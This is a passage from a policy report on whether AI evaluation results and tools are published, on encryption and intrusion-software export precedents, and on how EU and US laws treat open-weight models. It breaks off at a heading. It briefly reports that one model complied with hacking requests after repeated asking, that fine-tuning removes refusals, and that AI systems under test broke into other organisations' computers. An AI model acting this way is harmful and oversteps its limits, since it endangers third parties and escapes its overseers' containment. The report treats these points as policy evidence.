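Hospitals and small businesses probably gain more from published evaluation results than attackers do. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused in its exploit-writing tasks, and AISI reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times. A criminal could learn the same things in an afternoon by trying the models, but most of these organizations will never run such tests.

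Some details are exceptions to this argument. A biology test that covers exactly what a weapons-maker needs to know could serve as a study guide, so CAISI keeps its sensitive biology questions private, along with its 30 malicious hacking requests and the software that searches for new hijacking attacks. It publishes how it ran the tests and what it found. Keeping questions private also stops developers from training on them, as with CAISI's own programming test.

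Zhipu can't check GLM-5.2's poor result on that test because it can't see the questions. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting an independent laboratory repeat private tests before an unfavourable result blocks a release.

### Classified benchmarks and the reported order to CAISI

In June 2026 the US government moved toward much greater secrecy. In an executive order on June 2, President Trump told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI's cyber skills. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The order also led to a voluntary review of new models before release. The administration finalised the review's rules in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White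 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to hand over key documents in a public-records case, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and identifies National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The officials were reportedly worried that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

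In a June 26 letter, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and that open findings help other researchers.

CAISI then published its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, more than five weeks after the *Journal*'s story. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23 and updated it in August. If officials did give the order, they must have lifted it, made exceptions or never applied it to these models.

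The last two explanations fit what CAISI has published. The recent model assessments in NIST's list of CAISI updates all concern Chinese open-weight models. But this pattern began before June, as CAISI released an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1. In late 2024, under an earlier name, the centre published joint British-American tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models.

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the AP story, adds that in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt can't have been complete before the July assessments, but it may have begun after them. On November 24 the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, did publish draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating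 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until February 22. The guidance covers methods and doesn't assess any particular model. Even the July reports included American models only for comparison with Chinese ones.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off. Readers need those scores to estimate from the report how far GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models, and so does a regulator who measures marginal risk against closed models.

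Classification makes sense for some tests, such as a realistic simulation of a power company's network, which might reveal how to attack the real one. But developers can't prepare for a test they aren't allowed to see, and small developers are unlikely to have staff with security clearances. Taylor (2026), who founded CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". The government could partly meet this demand by keeping the dangerous tasks secret but publishing the skills they measure, the score that triggers a restriction and each model's result.

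Funding also limits what CAISI can do. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, so it depends on tools and tests that others publish.

### How published encryption code became exempt

Governments have faced this kind of choice before. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he would need an export licence, and he sued in 1995.

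A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the government couldn't require a licence to publish it. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. The court then decided to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it never became binding precedent.

The Commerce Department, which had taken over the encryption rules, loosened them in January 2000, before the rehearing. The lawsuit was one of several reasons. American software companies were also losing sales, and foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere.

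Under the new rules, anyone could export encryption source code without a licence if it was publicly available and they didn't charge a fee or royalty for products that others built with it. They only had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time they published. They still couldn't knowingly send the code to countries under embargo, but the department said that posting it on the open internet didn't count. In 2021 the department dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard methods.

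The rule depended on whether a program had been published, so officials didn't have to decide whether it was defensive or who might download it. They accepted that foreign governments and criminals would get the code too.

### How controls on hacking software caught defenders

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries, not including China, coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined it as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run someone else's instructions.

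The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the "technology" (in export law, technical know-how) for developing such software, which could include an explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

The rules exempted information in the public domain, but security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before attackers find out. Researchers might have needed a licence to warn a company abroad. The rules therefore burdened careful researchers more than those who posted an exploit online. In 2015 HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure about Japan's version of the controls. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version that year, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that it went back to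 renegotiate.

In 2017 the members agreed that the controls on know-how would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both definitions require that the information go to those responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the repair, and that the purpose be to resolve it. The controls on software still covered tools for creating and delivering intrusion software, but the members narrowed the wording on operating or communicating with it to "command and control". They also exempted tools that only deliver updates.

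| | Encryption, 2000 | Intrusion software, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What became exempt | Source code that anyone can get | Know-how shared to fix a flaw or deal with an attack |
| What decides | Whether the exporter has published it | Who receives it, and for what purpose |
| What stayed under control | Most unpublished encryption products, and knowing exports to embargoed countries | Systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and know-how shared for other purposes |

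### How well the precedents fit AI

Inspect, Petri and CyberGym consist of source code and ordinary text, so they closely resemble what Bernstein wanted to publish. Model weights resemble it less. The 1999 panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and it limited its ruling to code of that kind. It didn't extend the ruling to object code, which computers run and people can hardly read. Weights are even harder to read, so scientists learn from them mostly by experiment, as in the research on refusals.

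The harms also differ. Encryption software lets a criminal hide messages but not break into a hospital's computers, while a frontier model may be able to carry out much of the break-in. The encryption rules worked tolerably well partly because publishing the code gave attackers little besides privacy, so they are a weak precedent for regulating software that can attack by itself.

The US government stopped requiring licenses for published encryption partly because people could get it abroad. Supporters of open weights can make the same argument about Chinese models, but only for capabilities those models already have.

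A multiple-choice quiz is safer than a model because it only measures, but tests of hacking agents have a model take actions. OpenAI's use of ExploitGym ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, and Taylor notes that systems from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents happened because the testers failed to contain their models, not because the tests were published. A legal exemption for publishing a test therefore shouldn't excuse anyone from running it safely.

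The Wassenaar exemption suits people who test models and report what they find. It could also cover early access for security partners, like Zhipu's for GLM-5.3, but it can't easily cover a public release of weights, because the developer doesn't know who will receive them.

### What an exemption would have to specify

A law that protected evaluation tools would have to define them. If it covered anything that helps measure a model, a developer could call a set of attack exercises a benchmark and publish working exploits with it. If it protected only tools that nobody can use for training, it would exclude CyberGym. The encryption rules suggest a simpler approach, which is to exempt published test software and tasks but not model weights, exploits for unpatched flaws, or biological details that would be dangerous in any document.

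Researchers who test closed models need protection because their work looks much like an attack. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. An independent body could help decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't shut out their critics. The promise would be voluntary unless lawmakers required it. It would matter most for closed models, because researchers who download a model's weights don't need an account that the company could suspend.

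Existing American protections may not cover some research on AI models. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law against people doing good-faith security research, which means testing for or correcting a security flaw while taking care to avoid harm. Getting a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice may not count as finding a security flaw, and the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into bias and similar faults in generative AI, partly because it thought the main obstacles came from other sources, such as companies' terms of service.

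The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Accreditation would help companies decide whom to trust with unfiltered models. But if legal protection also required accreditation, it would exclude a student or hobbyist who finds a serious problem by chance. Lawmakers could instead protect anyone who meets a standard of conduct, as Wassenaar's members did, and require accreditation only for special access.

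The exemption would also have to say whom a tester should tell. With ordinary software, a private warning to the maker makes sense because the maker can fix the flaw. But an open-weight developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a tester who finds a dangerous capability might also need to warn the platforms hosting the model, the cloud companies running it and the organisations it could be used against. Wassenaar's definition covers reports to those responsible for remediation, so it might not cover all these warnings.

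## How European and US state laws separate open from closed models

American encryption rules exempted published source code. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts open-source AI models, but developers lose the exemption if their model is powerful enough. California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the largest models and have no separate rules for open weights.

### What European law asks of developers

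The AI Act calls a company that puts a model on the European market the model's "provider". The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the rule, gives four duties to every provider of a general-purpose model:

1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how the company trained and tested the model.
2. Give documentation to businesses that build the model into their own products.
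3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models don't need either kind of documentation. To qualify, they must use a free licence and publish the weights, the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and information on how to use it. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, unlike other foreign providers.

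In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) reasons that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. But it adds that the weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act gives developers of open models little relief. It saves them some paperwork but doesn't excuse them from its safety tests, which apply only to models with "systemic risk".

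### Which licences qualify

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The Commission gives examples of terms that would disqualify it:

- permission for research or non-commercial use only
- a ban on passing the model on
- extra terms for companies with more than a certain number of users
- a separate licence for certain commercial uses

Developers may ask for credit and require people to share modified versions on the same terms without losing the relief. They may also take modest precautions. They may check who is downloading the model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin, and they may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

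Indirectly charging for access also disqualifies a model. For example, a developer can't offer the model only on a website with paid advertisements, or collect users' personal data for anything except security. But the developer can sell optional extras such as technical support.

DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify as open source under the EU AI Act. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because larger firms that sell access to the model need a separate agreement. The Act requires less detail about training data than the Open Source Initiative does, so many models that the Initiative would call only open-weight can count as open source in Europe.

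### When the relief ends

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Article 55, summarised in *GPAI models*, requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by attacking it as an adversary might. The provider must also assess and reduce risks to the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

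An open licence doesn't change these duties, and the provider must also produce the documentation that isn't required for smaller open models. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open-source licence aren't sufficient reasons to exempt a model with systemic risk.

A provider can argue that a model above the threshold is safe enough to leave this category, for instance because it scores poorly on benchmarks. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can't base this argument on its safeguards, and it must comply while the Commission decides. This treats open and closed developers equally, since a closed developer can't leave the category by pointing to its filters.

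The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision, and must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

### One small model and one frontier model

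Suppose two companies publish free models under the MIT licence. A common way to estimate the operations used to train a model is to multiply its number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six.

| | Small open model | Frontier open model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8 billion | 400 billion |
| Training data | 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| Estimated operations | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
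| Presumed systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required |
| Technical documentation | Not required | Required |
| EU representative, if the developer is foreign | Not required | Required |
| Risk tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Not required | Required |

The second company can still publish its weights, because the Act doesn't forbid open releases of models with systemic risk.

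The same frontier model would fall below the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach it, the company would need to train a model with 400 billion weights on about 42 trillion tokens of data.

### People who modify a model

The Commission says that someone who modifies an open model becomes the provider of the new version only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the two models in the example, the thresholds are 1.6 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^24 operations, respectively.

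The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its provider takes on all the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't be expected to foresee the effects of such a large change.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 operations if the original model posed systemic risk and 10^23 otherwise.

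Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. The Commission's test therefore exempts a small business that adapts a model to its own documents, but it also exempts many people who make models more dangerous. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models, the fine-tuning took only about 0.05 percent of the original computing, some 600 times less than the test requires.

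The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", so it could still argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, but it would then have to identify who removed them.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission lets providers demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Providers who don't sign must show that they comply in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Meta refused to sign in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

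The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter repeats the Act's relief for open-source models. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, whether open or closed. Under that chapter, developers should have safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they plan to release the model.

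This standard is hard for open-weight models to meet, because no defence has yet stopped a determined attacker from fine-tuning a downloaded model. An open developer would probably have to show that its model is acceptably safe even with the refusals removed, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

The Code is more lenient about protecting weights from theft. Developers must protect a model's weights only until they publish them, and they are exempt from this commitment if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable model. The exemption is a marginal-risk test with the best open model as its baseline, so fewer models may need protection as open models improve.

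### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models started with only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

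The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office now expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. It sent extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk. It also set up a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models.

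In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and how they affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that asked for evaluations, market removals and fines to follow. Its signatories want the EU to check companies' claims about computing use and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare. A developer that understated how much computing it used in training could keep the open-source relief until this was discovered.

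Removing a model from the market works much better for closed models, because an order to take down an open model's files doesn't affect the copies people already have.

### California's abandoned shutdown rule

California legislators faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Open developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies held by others, so legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control before passing the bill. This change made compliance possible, but the duty no longer covered downloaded copies.

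Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Three later state bills dropped some of the vetoed bill's most controversial parts, including liability for developers, and focused on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, follows an approach called "trust but verify", which experts first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policies. An open developer can comply with most of these requirements, since it can publish a safety plan without controlling every copy of its model.

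### Three laws from one template

New York and Illinois copied most of California's approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely match those in the California and New York laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
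| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Exemption for open weights | No | No | No |

Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a model. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a small AI subsidiary of a large corporation counts as a large developer.

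AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois goes further by requiring audits by someone with no financial interest in the developer. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

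### How the state laws apply to published weights

None of the three laws creates a separate category for open weights, but all three cover them. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state Senate, uses the same words. Both exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a developer could share weights with testers before the duties tied to release applied.

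Open developers can meet most of the duties that apply at release, because they can assess risks, hire outside evaluators and publish a report before they upload the weights. Large developers must also protect "unreleased" weights from theft or unauthorised changes. Because this duty covers only unreleased weights, a developer can publish its weights without breaching it.

Duties that continue after release depend more on the developer's control over the model. Large developers must explain how they identify and respond to serious incidents. The developer of an open model may learn of an incident only from the news, and may be able to do little more than publish a warning.

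New York's reporting deadline starts when a developer determines that a serious incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. An open developer therefore doesn't break the law by failing to report an incident it couldn't see, but the state gets less information about open models. Governor Kathy Hochul acknowledged this problem in her signing memo. If someone unaffiliated with the developer has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

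One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that causes death or injury. This wording would probably not cover a downloaded open model that someone fine-tuned and used to hurt people, because an open licence authorises people to obtain and modify the weights. The developer might still have to report the incident as a catastrophe or a loss of control.

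The Illinois bill also requires a large developer to keep each full audit report for as long as a model is "deployed plus 5 years". With a closed model, the five years start when the developer switches the model off. The developer of an open model could argue that they start when it takes down its own files, but if copies elsewhere count as deployment, it would have to keep the report indefinitely.

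The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what people fear from open models. Under the New York and Illinois texts, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal directs personally, using exploits written by a model, would therefore fall outside that part of the definition, even if it shut down a hospital system.

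Both texts also disregard information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a comparable AI model. A developer could exclude instructions found in a textbook, but not instructions available only from a rival's open model. For information, the laws therefore measure marginal risk against a world without such models, so developers can't justify each release by pointing to the previous one.

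### Four devices and their hard cases

The European and state laws separate models or developers in four ways.

| Device | Where it appears | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption by licence | AI Act, for open models without systemic risk | What the developer lets others do with the model |
| Computing threshold | AI Act (10^25); all three states (10^26) | How much computing training took |
| Revenue threshold | All three states | How much the company earns |
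| Duties tied to control | Market removal in the EU; responding to incidents in the states | Whether the developer can still act on the model |

The EU's exemption for open models depends on the licence, which determines who can use a model but doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Two models with identical weights would be treated differently if one developer charged large companies and the other didn't. The EU limits this problem by removing the exemption for the models it thinks pose the greatest risk.

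#### A small model with dangerous skills

Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-weight model on the outputs of a frontier model, and the smaller model becomes very good at writing exploits. It could still qualify for the European relief, and it would be well below both computing thresholds. The state revenue test wouldn't cover the company either, because it applies only to developers that have also trained a frontier model.

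New York's first version of the RAISE Act tried to solve this by covering models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Its strictest rules were for companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Lawmakers dropped the distillation rule when they adopted California's definitions, before the law took effect.

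The EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities is better suited to this case. But someone has to discover the capability first, and if they do so after the weights are online, the new duties come too late to keep the model from spreading. The Commission could avoid this only if the developer or an outside tester warned it before release.

Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that frontier models are hard to define because a broad definition burdens fairly harmless ones. Lowering the European threshold to cover the 8-billion-weight model would also cover thousands of others that can't write exploits. Testing models for particular dangerous skills would be more precise but would cost more than counting training operations, which developers can do before training ends.

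#### A rich startup with little revenue

A new company could raise billions of dollars, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and publish the weights before it had much revenue. The three states would require it to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but their revenue tests would exempt it from needing a safety framework or catastrophic-risk assessments. The EU has no revenue test and would require it to assess systemic risk.

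Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, because rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date. Revenue is a simple way to identify these companies, but it works better for those that sell access than for those that give models away. Counting spending on AI development would include a startup that spends heavily but gives its models away, while still leaving out most universities and hobbyists.

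#### A foreign developer with no local office

European law applies to a developer anywhere in the world that, as part of its business, uploads a model for people in the EU to download, even if it charges nothing. The Commission treats the uploader as the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties by hosting someone else's model. If the developer ignores a fine and has no property in Europe, the Commission may be unable to collect it.

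A developer that clearly forbids distribution and use of its model in the EU can avoid becoming the model's provider there. If a European business still builds the model into a product, that business becomes the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the business would then need to assess and reduce the dangers of a model it didn't train. This gives regulators a company they can reach, though it may know very little about how the model works.

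The New York law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to IRMI. A public download would probably count as deployment there. From 2027, the Illinois bill forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. State officials would still have trouble penalising a company in Beijing that has no American assets.

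These laws have more influence over foreign companies that also sell services, such as Zhipu, which could lose paying subscribers. A developer that only releases model weights and earns nothing abroad has much less reason to comply.

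## US federal testing and the exemption for open models

California, New York and Illinois impose the same duties on frontier developers whether or not they publish weights. The Trump administration has treated open models more leniently. It has encouraged companies to publish them, and the review of dangerous new models that it set up in 2026 covered only closed ones.

### From the Action Plan to a review of new models

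In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI. That July his administration published America's AI Action Plan, which backed open models for commercial, scientific and diplomatic reasons. Officials wrote that startups could build on open models without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and agencies could use them on data too sensitive to send to a closed model's provider. They hoped American open models would become standards around the world. They proposed helping startups and academics get computing power, and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models. But they left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights.

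The plan also gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for national security risks. This testing conflicts with support for open models only if it shows that a model somebody wants to publish is dangerous.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, sets out four steps:

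1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber skills.
2. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

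Developers can decline the last two steps but not the designation. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that the NSA would make the designation using a test that developers can neither see nor contest. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

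Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. "Publication" covers open weights, but the order doesn't otherwise distinguish open models from closed ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss important models if developers refused to take part or if officials defined "covered" too narrowly.

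The order also treats AI as a defensive technology. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse could do more than the review to reduce the risk from open models, because patches keep protecting people after attackers have the weights. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

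The review was also less voluntary than it looked. That same month, the administration used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argues that the United States was essentially running a licensing system for frontier models while denying it, and that officials were apparently inventing the rules as they went. Closed developers therefore had good reason to cooperate, and the exemption was worth more to open developers than it would have been if the review were truly voluntary.

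### The August framework

Officials previewed the framework for these reviews to AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on people briefed on the meetings, a covered frontier model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Officials hadn't clearly defined the last two conditions. The framework also included a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

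A participating developer would keep its model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. An open developer could do all of this before publishing the weights, so these conditions don't explain the exemption.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told executives at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The week before, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries. Mitchell doesn't report what they discussed.

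The definition also leaves unclear how to classify a model whose weights are published after it goes on sale. Moonshot and Zhipu both sold access to their newest models before publishing the weights. If an American company did the same, its model would be closed at launch and open a few weeks later. Officials would have to decide whether to classify it by the developer's plans or its current status.

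Because the White House kept the framework secret, outsiders can't check whether officials have extended it since August. The administration has also sought broader promises from companies. On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

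Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives December 31 as the deadline for the auditors.

These commitments apply to companies, so they could cover open models that the August framework leaves out. Meta and Nvidia have both published weights, and an auditor could ask how they test models before release. But being hired doesn't give an auditor the power to stop a release. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

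### Foreign and small developers

Supporters of the exemption argue that an American review can't bind foreign developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, another source said companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese companies don't care about.

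They are right about the review's limits, but these depend on where a developer is based, not on whether it publishes weights. A Chinese company could ignore the review for a closed model too, and Nvidia could easily submit an open one.

The argument is stronger when it is about competition. Zhipu replaced GLM-5.2 with a much better model within two months, so a 30-day wait would handicap an American competitor. Customers who didn't want to wait could download the Chinese model instead.

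The exemption also creates a competitive problem, because American closed developers face a review that Chinese open developers avoid. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser under Biden, told Axios that this could give Chinese companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Reviewing American open models wouldn't remove the Chinese companies' advantage, since Chinese models would still be outside the system. The government would need other measures, such as restrictions on who may use those models.

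Supporters also worry about the burden on small developers. A university laboratory can't easily provide secure storage, detailed access logs and staff to answer the NSA's questions. But the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, and Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. A capability threshold therefore protects most small developers without an exemption for open weights. The exception would be a small company that fine-tuned a large open model until it was exceptionally good at hacking. The review would burden that company, but the government would have good reason to test its model.

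### Exempting the releases nobody can recall

Critics object that the exemption covers the releases that most need advance testing, because developers of open models have to act on any danger before they publish the weights.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from review. On this view, every developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, and publishing the weights is a separate business decision.

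A voluntary review can't guarantee that a developer will hold back a dangerous open model, but it could give defenders time. During the 30 days, government staff could use the model to search important software for flaws. If trusted partners then got early access, they could start fixing those flaws before attackers had the weights. Zhipu's partners had at most eleven days for this with GLM-5.3.

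The exemption's practical effect depends on how officials define "state-of-the-art". If a model has to match the overall frontier, few American open models would qualify even without the exemption, so ending it would add little burden for developers and few reviews. A fixed threshold for cyber skill could cover more models, such as an American open model that wrote exploits as well as GLM-5.3.

The arguments for exempting small or weak models are therefore better than the arguments for exempting all open models. If officials dropped "closed-source" from the definition, small developers would keep most of their protection, and the government could examine the first American open model with frontier-level hacking skills.

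### Three bills in Congress

Some federal bills have explicitly covered open releases. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, so developers could not avoid the bill's duties by arguing that publishing weights differs from selling a service.

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By early December members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

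| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval of each advanced model | Government safety standards |
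| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The power to block a release would be useful for an open model only before its weights spread.

#### The FRONTIER Act

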